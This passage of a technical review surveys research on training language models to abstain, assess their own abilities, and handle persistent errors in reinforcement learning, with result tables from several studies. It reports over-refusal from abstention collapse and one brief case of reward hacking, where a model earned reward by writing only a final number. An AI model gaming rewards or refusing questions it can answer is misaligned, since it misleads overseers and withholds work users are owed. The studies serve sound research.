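In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before training, and without the "I don't know" option, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen3-4B 67.5%. The threshold in the table is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, according to the general rule given earlier. The table's other figures are percentages.

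| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

As the reward for abstaining rose, Granite's abstention rate went from 0% to 100%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but chance can't explain a change this large. At a reward of 0, Granite still showed some skill in choosing which questions to answer, since about 70% of the answers it gave were right. But it had lost about two-thirds of the right answers it gave before training.

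The results on mathematics show the drawback more clearly. Granite initially solved 49.6% of the problems. When Jha and colleagues allowed it to abstain, it did so on about 0.03% of them, so only about one in 400 groups of eight would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained, though its accuracy rose to 66.0%.

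To get the model to start abstaining, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it as in R-Tuning, relabelling the questions it had got wrong with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 21.3% of the problems right and 33.7% wrong, and abstained on 44.4%. The run with relabelling used a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, while the run without it used −0.25. This difference made relabelling look better than it was, since the relabelled model got only 8.6% right with a reward of −0.25.

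Much of the gap between 66.0% and 21.3% probably reflects problems that the model could have learned to solve. Training without relabelling cut the share of failed problems from 50.4% to 34.0%, so the model could learn to solve about a third of the problems it initially failed. Relabelling taught it to give up on that third as well as the rest. The relabelled model was also less accurate on the problems it attempted (39%) than the starting model was on all problems.

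The extra stage of fine-tuning may have caused some of this damage regardless of the labels. When Jha and colleagues instead assigned "I don't know" to a random 30% of questions, accuracy on mathematics ended at 35.0%, so random labels did less harm than labels based on the model's failures. They blame the number of labels, since the model answered "I don't know" about 60% of the time after fine-tuning on its failures.

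### Answering better or abstaining better

A model that makes fewer errors after abstention training may have learned which questions to decline, how to answer more questions correctly, or both. Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by comparing methods at matched coverage. If an abstention-trained model answers 60% of questions, they let the starting model answer every question and then discard the 40% of answers that a separate confidence estimate rates least certain.

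They then split the risk at coverage c into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the share of all questions that the starting model gets wrong. G_ans, which measures answering ability, is the number of answers that training changed from wrong to right, minus the number it changed from right to wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. It is the share, among questions the trained model declines to answer, that the starting model got wrong.

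Suppose the starting model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the trained model answers 60. Training corrects five of those answers and spoils two, so G_ans is 3/60, or 0.05. The starting model got 32 of the 40 withheld questions wrong, so G_dis is 0.8. That leaves 50 − 3 − 32 = 15 errors among 60 answers, a risk of 25%. A filter that withheld equally well but left the answers unchanged would leave 18 errors, a risk of 30%.

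Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with three models and three sets of factual questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, the starting model had been wrong on 84.29% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer. For the outside filters, the figure was 59.47% when confidence was estimated from the average probability of the answer's tokens, 74.84% when the model was asked whether its own answer was true, and 84.64% with semantic entropy, which was computed from ten additional answers per question.

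So a good outside estimator identified errors as well as the model trained to abstain. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it answered better, with an average G_ans of 5.07%, while a filter can't correct answers. This result is awkward for the view that persistent errors should teach abstention, because the part of the training that a filter couldn't replace was learning to give more correct answers.

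Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training the model only for accuracy and filtering its answers afterwards, which they call TAPS. They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, another reinforcement learning method that rewards abstention. The table gives the average risk in percent. In each row, the filters are set to match the coverage of the abstention-trained model. The probe is the small classifier described earlier, which takes the model's internal activity as input.

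| Abstention training | Its own risk | No training, semantic entropy filter | Accuracy training, semantic entropy filter | Accuracy training, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 22.83 | 20.86 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 25.53 | 22.55 |
| TruthRL | 26.93 | 31.29 | 27.39 | 26.04 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no further training. The results for TruthRL were much closer. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. TAPS with a probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.49 points lower overall. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.05 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's average risk was 0.30 points lower.

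TAPS has a clearer advantage in control, because a developer who wants fewer errors can raise the filter's threshold without retraining the model. With TruthRL, changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine cases. Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect over the same range on CRAG, where the abstention rate rose from 15.4% to 33.7%.

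### Why answer rates collapse

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues raised TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9. At −1, the same reward as for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped sharply, and further increases changed it little. With a reward of −0.9, the model should still have attempted any question it had more than a 5% chance of answering correctly.

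The GRPO formula may explain much of this jump. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between the rewards, so even a slightly higher reward for abstaining strongly pushes the model toward it.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how abstention can spread to questions the model knows well. They write the model's probability of answering as σ(v), where v is a number computed from the question and σ converts it into a probability. A small change in v changes this probability in proportion to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). That factor is 0.25 for a model that answers half the time and about 0.001 for one that answers once in 1,000 times.

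The factor weakens the effect of the reward, because a model that almost never answers is almost never rewarded for a correct answer. It also weakens the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which developers rely on to prevent extreme changes. The penalty's effect on the probability of answering shrinks at the same rate as the reward's.

In their analysis, collapse requires three conditions. Answering every training question must score worse on average than abstaining. The decision to answer must depend on an internal signal shared across questions, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones. The model must also be able to abstain during training.

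Che and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, where the model's first token had to indicate whether it would answer or refuse. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model knew well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the rewards for the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, which showed that penalties on questions the model couldn't answer had caused it to refuse questions it knew.

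A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for roughly 6,000 steps, then partly recovered. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65.

The results of Jha and colleagues fit the first of these conditions well. Answering everything scores worse than abstaining when the model's accuracy is below the threshold. Granite's accuracy of 46.8% is above the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.375, where it rarely abstained, and below those of 0.5 and 0.65, where it abstained on 78% and 100% of questions. Qwen's accuracy of 67.5% is above all four thresholds, and it never collapsed. A training set of persistent errors would almost certainly meet this condition, because the model does badly on those questions.

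However, TruthRL and TIAR reduced errors without collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that the training data for both, which was curated or came with retrieved documents, may not have met the first condition. They tested one family of models themselves, on question mixtures chosen to meet that condition. They did not test free-form refusals, which is how most models abstain.

Like TAPS, their remedy keeps the decision to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and learns to report its confidence, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. The training reward is that of RLCR with double the weight on correctness. Under RLCR, an honest model's expected reward is p², which hardly changes when p is close to 0, so the model has little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. The extra weight maintains that incentive. The 7-billion-parameter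 model trained this way ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

### The case for keeping abstention in the model

Defenders of abstention training can reply that some outside filters are likely to miss persistent errors. A semantic entropy filter accepts an answer that the model keeps repeating, so it would let through many of the errors that persisted in *Feedback Friction*. Abstention training uses the answer key, so in principle it can teach the model to decline even these questions. A probe is also trained with the answer key and might catch these errors too.

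But reinforcement learning can teach abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times out of eight, there is no abstention to reward. Granite, similarly, almost never abstained in mathematics. The developer would have to introduce abstention some other way, such as by fine-tuning on a modest number of examples of it.

Filters also have practical drawbacks. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers to every question. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled answers and access to the model's internal activity, which people who use a model through a company's interface usually don't have. A model trained to abstain needs neither the extra answers nor a probe.

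A developer can also combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B to filter the answers the model chose to give. On two of the three datasets, this combination sometimes had a lower risk than TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS did better at higher coverage. On TriviaQA there was little difference. Adding the probe can only reduce coverage, because it cannot supply an answer when the model has declined to give one.

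Another reply is based on research on search agents, which look up documents over several steps before they answer. Whether such an agent can answer a question depends partly on what it finds, so a fixed list of questions to decline suits it poorly. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed TAPS, trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that combine several facts. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained an agent without preparatory fine-tuning and gave it a reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. With no reward for refusing, it got 49.3% right.

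Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for refusing separately for each question. They first estimate the chance p that an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly, treating anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for refusing is then

1 − p^γ,

where γ, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, refusing pays better than answering when p is below 0.5. With γ = 0.2, the break-even point is about 0.25, so the agent has reason to attempt harder questions. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, and raises it if the agent refuses less often.

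For an agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples, training with γ = 0.2 raised the share of its answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered the share of all questions it answered correctly from 55.2% to 52.9%. The refusal rate rose steadily with γ, from 1.2% at γ = 0 to 38.3% at γ = 1, so training can control how often a model abstains, although each value of γ needs its own training run.

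The adjusted reward improved control more than it improved the agent's choices. With a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing, an agent with the same preparation refused 23.9% of questions and got 64.9% of its answers right. AWA-RL with γ = 0.25 refused 22.5% and got 66.4% right, which is only slightly better at nearly the same coverage. *To Answer or to Abstain* doesn't compare AWA-RL with an outside filter, and the TAPS experiments don't yet include agents.

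Using rewards also partly addresses the objection about questions that the model could have learned. Relabelling makes "I don't know" the only correct response to a failed question. Under AWA-RL with γ = 0.2, refusing a question that the earlier agent never solved has a basic reward of about 0.45, but a right answer still earns 1. If the agent finds the answer later in training, the reward therefore favours answering over refusing. This works only if the agent still attempts the question sometimes, which it would stop doing if its answer rate collapsed.

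## The view that the model should learn the limits of its abilities

On this view, an error that persists after criticism is evidence that the model is unreliable at that kind of task. The model might learn, for example, that it often drops carries in long additions even after a warning. This is broader than learning when to say "I don't know", because the model can act on it before it has an answer. It might send 47 × 86 to a calculator, ask a person for help, or stop halfway. This matters most for agents that edit files or run commands, because they can do damage before they admit that they can't do the task.

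### Why a second failure is better evidence

A single failure is weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of its abilities. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's expected accuracy on a question as the share of right answers it would give if it answered infinitely many times, and one answer can be a poor estimate of that share. A failure after valid criticism should be stronger evidence, because the criticism removes some of the common reasons for failing. The literature doesn't seem to contain this argument for persistent errors, but Bayes' rule shows how it would work.

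Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a kind of task is beyond a model. If it is, the model solves 5% of such tasks at the first attempt and 10% after valid criticism. If it isn't, the model solves 60% at first and 85% after criticism. These numbers are only illustrative. After one failure, the chance that the task is beyond the model is

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50.

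A second failure multiplies each of the two terms by its chance of failing again. After criticism, that chance is 0.90 for the first term and 0.15 for the second. On a fresh attempt, it is 0.95 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

| Evidence | Chance that the task is beyond the model |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One failure | 50% |
| Two failures, without criticism | 71% |
| Two failures, the second after valid criticism | 86% |

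If the critic writes only "incorrect", a second failure may be only slightly stronger evidence of a limit than a failed fresh attempt. Faulty answer keys also weaken the evidence. If one key in ten is wrong and the model always fails on those questions, the 86% falls to 71%.

A second failure may also reveal a different limit from the one the developer had in mind. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave better first answers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was worse at revising them. The right lesson for a model like GPT-5 could be to keep attempting such tasks but hand them over after one criticism instead of revising again.

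### How well models forecast their own success

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the probability that a model assigns to knowing the answer to a question. Models could predict to some extent which questions they would get right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the idea to agents that work through many steps. Three models were given 100 software repair tasks, and a second agent, built on the same model as the first, forecast whether each attempt would succeed.

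As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident. Forecasts made before the work were slightly better at identifying failures, even though the forecasting agent had less information, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking repair makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one case, the forecast chance of success was 45% beforehand because the agent doubted it could find the exact name of a browser setting. The forecast rose to 82% once there was a neat patch to review, but the patch failed.

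Forecasts made during a task would be the most useful for deciding when to stop, but they were disappointing. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell nearly as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned tasks that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

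Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from failing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. The model could decline any contract, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. It could see its earlier contracts and their outcomes and learn from them in context, but its weights did not change.

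Every model kept predicting success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nonetheless became more cautious, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which raised its profits. It had learned that it often fails, but it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong and supply the correct answer. Nearly all wrote questions they could clearly answer. The request is close to self-defeating, since a model that can supply the answer usually knows it, but no model raised this objection.

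These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may forecast better, though Barkan and colleagues found no general trend of improvement in newer models except among Claude models. None of the three studies trained models to forecast, so the results don't show how much training could improve forecasts.

### Training a model to judge its own ability

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To label the questions, they had the original model attempt each one five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if any attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question needed three right answers to count, because it is easier to guess.

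Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the labels with GRPO, which gave the model a reward of +1 when its choice matched the label and −1 when it didn't. The untrained Qwen models chose to solve almost everything, so in most groups all the choices were the same and gave no training signal, much as when every answer in a group is wrong. They therefore began with questions on which the model's 16 sampled choices disagreed.

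Each score below is the average of how well a model identifies the questions it can solve and how well it identifies those it can't, with 1 being perfect. The percentages show how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Model and subject | Score before training | Score after label fine-tuning | Accuracy kept | Score after GRPO | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.53 | 0.40 | 10.5% | 0.80 | 98.8% |
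| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13.3% | 0.80 | 100.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89.2% | 0.77 | 101.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.42 | 0.31 | 20.7% | 0.64 | 101.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, science | 0.45 | 0.20 | 6.7% | 0.57 | 100.3% |

Fine-tuning on labels alone often destroyed the ability that the labels described. GRPO left that ability intact and usually produced the best judgement as well. Gentler forms of fine-tuning preserved most of the model's accuracy, but still produced worse judgement than GRPO in a follow-up comparison on two of the models.

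A model could score well here simply by learning which questions are hard for models in general. Yang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the choices of trained Qwen models on 722 programming problems with the success rates of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After controlling for OLMoE's success rate, they found partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 between the Qwen models' choices and their own success rates. The correlations with OLMoE's success rate, controlling for the Qwen models' own, were only 0.04 to 0.09. The Qwen models had therefore learned something about their own abilities, though not much.

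Even an imperfect judgement was useful. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of the mathematics questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 80% when it chose 73 questions to delegate to a much larger model, compared with 72% when the 73 questions were chosen at random.

The same judgement can help a developer choose what to teach next. Yang and colleagues selected medical exam questions that the model was likely to delegate, left out extreme cases, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 42% to between 56% and 57%, while training on the whole pool raised it only to 48%. A limit found this way is a reason to teach the model the correct solution, so a developer can hold both views.

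### Falling back without stored labels

Arora and colleagues give the model a reward of 1 for success and c for falling back, so it learns during training when falling back is the better choice, without labeled questions. With ordinary methods, this failed in a way that abstention training often does. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, agents trained with GRPO and a similar method soon went to the safe square every time.

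Their remedy is to maximize

(1 − c) log p_success + c log(1 − p_error).

The logarithm preserves the model's incentive to solve tasks. A drop in the chance of success from 10% to 1% lowers the ordinary expected reward by only 0.09, but it lowers the first term as much as a drop from 100% to 10% would. The training method estimates both probabilities from a group of answers. If all of them are wrong, it gives them the same weight, so the model still learns nothing from that group.

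Researchers trained one model on mathematics with five levels of caution, which a user selects with a sentence in the prompt. On AIME problems, moving from the boldest level to the most cautious reduced the share answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9% and the share answered correctly by 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the boldest setting answered every problem, the most cautious one declined to answer nearly three-quarters of them and got about two-thirds of the rest right.

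Falling back in this experiment means writing "I don't know". Minesweeper is a better test of acting on a limit, because the model has to decide at every turn whether to risk another square. When the model also got a reward for ending the game safely but unfinished, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When only winning was rewarded, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, with the errors concentrated in the last turns, when gambling was the only way left to get a reward. Arora and colleagues haven't tested the method on coding agents, where a safe fallback would be especially valuable.

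### Stopping during an attempt

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat stopping as one more action that the model can take at any token. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1, which stands for the worth of handing the question to a person or a better model. At each token, the value V is the chance that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. Their rule is to stop as soon as

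V < r.

Suppose r is 0.3 and a faulty step lowers V from 0.6 to 0.2. Continuing to the end would earn 0.2 on average, while stopping earns 0.3.

With exact values, this rule never does worse on average than finishing every answer. But it can do worse than a rule that waits a little longer before deciding, since an attempt that looks hopeless at one point sometimes recovers.

In practice, V has to be estimated. Davidov and colleagues had the model write complete answers, then trained a probe on its internal activity without changing the model itself. Every position in an answer got the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the probe learned to predict from a partial answer whether the final answer would be right.

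They tested two models on competition mathematics and set the threshold so that each model stopped on 90% of attempts. The table gives the percentage of finished attempts that had the right answer.

| Model | Never stopping | Best rule that decides at a fixed point | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16 | 34 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 75 | 91 |

Stopping nine out of ten attempts is extreme, but the rule also beat the alternatives at every lower rate tested. On average, it stopped attempts in the first half of the text.

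The probe identified which attempts were going wrong while they were still under way, which the agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues had failed to do. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models were very different. Still, the probe's success fits the earlier evidence that a model's internal activity can contain information about errors that is missing from its stated confidence.

A developer could train the same kind of probe on revisions, with the criticism included in the text. The developer would label persistent errors 0 and successful corrections 1, and the probe might learn to predict when a revision will fail.

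### Whether a limit extends beyond one question

The Bayesian calculation assumed that the developer already knew which kind of task an error belonged to, but this is hard to tell in practice. Jiang and colleagues found that different models got stuck on different questions, and found no sign that models resisted feedback more when problems were more complex. The first finding matters little, because each model only has to learn its own limits. The second is a bigger problem, because complexity would have been the most obvious way to group the errors.

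Subject is also a poor way to group a model's persistent errors. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, and that subject expertise did not explain the variation. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable. A model that concluded from a few persistent errors that it was bad at medicine would probably hand over many medical questions it could answer.

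Judging each question separately seems to carry over better to other subjects. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science and tested it on mathematics, where it scored 0.78, almost as high as after training on mathematics itself. Training on mathematics worked less well for science, scoring 0.51 against 0.64 after training on science. Training on either subject also improved judgement on programming problems, from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. Davidov and colleagues' probe transferred between school mathematics and competition problems with little loss.

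*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports a similar result for asking a person for help. Training on database queries improved the model's requests for help on software tasks, and vice versa. But the tasks leave out information the model needs, and a model can learn to notice a missing detail without learning anything about its own ability.

All these methods trained the model on a mixture of questions it could and couldn't handle. If the training data contained only persistent errors, nearly every label in Yang and colleagues' scheme would be "delegate", and a model could earn almost the full reward by delegating everything. The developer therefore also needs similar questions that the model can solve, as in calibration training.

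### Whether the lesson goes out of date

A record of failures describes the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that produced it, and further training is supposed to improve the model's abilities. Suppose a model learns to hand over a kind of task it solves 10% of the time, when later training would have raised that to 60%. It may keep handing the task over and so make no attempts that could reveal the improvement.

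Training a model on labels of its ability can change that ability, which makes the labels out of date. Yang and colleagues followed Qwen3-4B through three rounds of label fine-tuning on science questions. Its accuracy collapsed, and its choices increasingly matched the original labels rather than its actual ability. With GRPO, its choices continued to match both the labels and its ability. Across eight experiments with GRPO, 4.5% of the labels changed when they retested the trained models, slightly less than the 5.4% they expected from random variation between attempts.

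That result shows that a careful method can teach a model the limits of its abilities without changing those abilities. But those experiments trained only self-assessment. Later training in mathematics will change what the model can solve, so its earlier self-assessment may become outdated. Yang and colleagues came closest to simulating this when they used a model trained to judge Qwen3-8B's ability to decide which questions the weaker Qwen3-1.7B should attempt. The share of questions it chose to attempt exceeded the weaker model's accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when the judge and model were properly matched.

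One reply is to keep measuring the model's ability. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's success rate on each training question and updates the estimate whenever the question comes up, giving older results less weight. Suppose a model fails a question eight times and later solves it in five attempts out of eight. If every success rate is treated as equally likely at the start, counting all 16 attempts equally gives an estimate of 33%. Counting the older attempts half as much gives 43%, which is closer to the model's present ability.

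Qu and colleagues use these estimates to choose training questions. Their method matched one that tests candidate questions directly, while generating only 21% as many answers. A developer could use the same estimates to update the labels for self-assessment. AWA-RL, the search-agent method of Zhang and colleagues, updates only partially because it makes its estimate for each question once, at the start. Its later corrections depend on the refusal rate of a whole batch, so they can make the agent more willing to answer overall but can't adjust for one particular question having become easy.

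Arora and colleagues train the model without stored labels, since each reward depends on what the current model has just done. What the model learns about its limits is therefore up to date when training ends, but later training on something else could still make it out of date.

A different reply is to keep the record outside the weights. Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, give each of three GPT-4 agents a success rate p for each of several kinds of task, such as coding or mathematics. After a task, the system updates the rate by

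p ← p + 0.1 (r − p),

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Five failures in a row lower a rate of 0.70 to 0.41, and the influence of old results fades over about ten tasks. The system combines this rate with the agent's stated confidence and offers the task to the other agents if the result is too low.

On 700 tasks that Wang and Shu compiled, accuracy was 82.4% when the success rates were updated and 79.2% when they stayed fixed. The gain is modest, and each update requires a verdict on the agent's work, which ordinary users often can't supply. Broad categories such as "coding" also have the same problem as grouping by subject. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) describes finer records, kept for each skill and context, with the number of results behind each one. An agent keeps these records about other agents it might delegate to, so it learns those agents' limits.

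An outside record is easy to correct, and a developer can delete it when a new checkpoint replaces the old one. But the record changes what the system does without changing the model's weights, so the model learns nothing from a persistent error through training.

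## The view that the model should learn nothing from these cases

Deleting persistent errors is simpler than keeping an outside record of them, and there are two good reasons to do it. Using these errors may take more resources than the resulting learning justifies, and some may not be errors at all, because the answer key is wrong. The evidence for both reasons comes from work on ordinary questions, where the model was not criticized.

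### Dropping groups with identical scores

Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from an all-wrong group, but including the group in the batch still does some harm. If the update is an average over 512 groups and 40% of them contribute nothing, the update shrinks by 40%, and chance variation in the other groups matters more.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, remove such groups with a step they call dynamic sampling. The model writes G answers to each question, and the pipeline keeps the group only if

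0 < number of right answers < G.

It drops any group that fails the test and tries new questions until the batch is full. Each batch held 512 questions with 16 answers each. If 40% of groups fail, the model has to attempt about 853 questions to fill a batch, which means writing about 13,650 answers instead of 8,192.

Training still reached the same accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes to GRPO, and adding it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. However, the filter also drops groups in which every answer is right, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced it to deal with the growing number of those groups. Their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping groups in which every answer is wrong.

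Another comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight used more compute without improving accuracy. Its explanation is that the filter can remove the right answers to a question and leave only wrong ones. But the method in *DAPO* keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the two studies may not have tested quite the same method.

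Groups with identical scores are common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, counted them during an ordinary GRPO run on the MATH dataset, with eight answers per group. Such groups appeared in 59% of the 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% near the end. Late in training, groups with only correct answers presumably outnumbered groups with only wrong ones.

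A more direct experiment appears in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered MATH questions 512 times each, and the researchers picked out 190 that it had either always solved or never solved. When they trained the model on these alone, the reward signal vanished. Only the penalty for drifting away from the starting model remained, and it pulled the model back towards where it began. This confirms the arithmetic, though the set mixed easy questions with impossible ones. (DAPO leaves out the drift penalty, so there even that pull would be missing.)

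The same researchers trained three models on parts of the MATH dataset. Leaving out the questions that a model had failed in all eight trial attempts raised its average score on five tests by 0.4 to 1.0 points, compared with training on all the questions. Gains this small could be luck. Training only on the failed questions lowered the three models' averages by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

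Training on these cases did harm, even if the failures themselves give no signal, because a model that fails a question eight times can still get it right during training. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, however the model arrived at it. On one geometry problem, the model earned its reward by writing only the number 40. The researchers then trained it on that problem alone for 58 steps. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. A lucky success on a very hard question can therefore do more damage than many failures, which is a reason to leave such questions out, or at least to check the reasoning behind a rare success before rewarding it.

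### What the filter may throw away

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO's filter removes the hardest questions most often, because every question gets the same number of attempts. Training then concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. If the model solves a question once in 50 attempts on average, DAPO with 16 attempts per question would drop it nearly three times out of four.

The objection is weaker if the alternative is plain GRPO, where the model would have learned nothing from the same group anyway. The filter doesn't remove a question permanently, so it can come up again later, when the model may have improved. The filter does give up the chance to get a signal from the group in some other way, such as by adding criticism or further attempts.

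Deleting these cases also saves less compute than it seems to. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Train Less, Learn More* that filtering wastes the answers the model has already written. In their training runs, more than 35% of questions ended without a right answer. Similarly, by the time a pipeline identifies a persistent error, it has already produced two answers and a criticism, so deleting the case saves only the compute for the update. To save more, the developer would have to predict which questions the model will keep getting wrong and skip them. The difficulty estimates of Qu and colleagues might make this possible.

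Zhang, Han and colleagues also report a correlation that seems to count against discarding these cases. They compared two versions of GRPO, one stronger than the other, at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of problems on which every attempt had failed and divided each version's test score by the better of the two scores. The correlation between the share of unsolved problems and this relative score was −0.86, so a larger share tended to go with a lower relative score.

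The correlation doesn't show that neglecting the unsolved problems lowered the scores. A better model solves more training problems and does better on tests, so ability alone could produce the correlation. Suppose at one checkpoint the stronger version leaves 30% of problems unsolved and scores 40, while the weaker leaves 40% unsolved and scores 36. Their relative scores are 1 and 0.9. These numbers fit the pattern even if the unsolved problems had no effect on either version.

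The checkpoints also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because there were only two versions and successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other. Most importantly, neither measure shows what the training did with the unsolved problems. To find out whether discarding them does harm, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same problems, dropping the all-wrong groups for one copy and using them for the other. Zhang, Han and colleagues' method, AERO, gives failed questions extra attempts, but it also changes which answers to other questions the model trains on, so its results don't isolate the effect either.

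### Training on wrong answers alone

Discarding wrong answers means losing whatever useful information they hold. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that they hold a good deal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One copy of the model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts.

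| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
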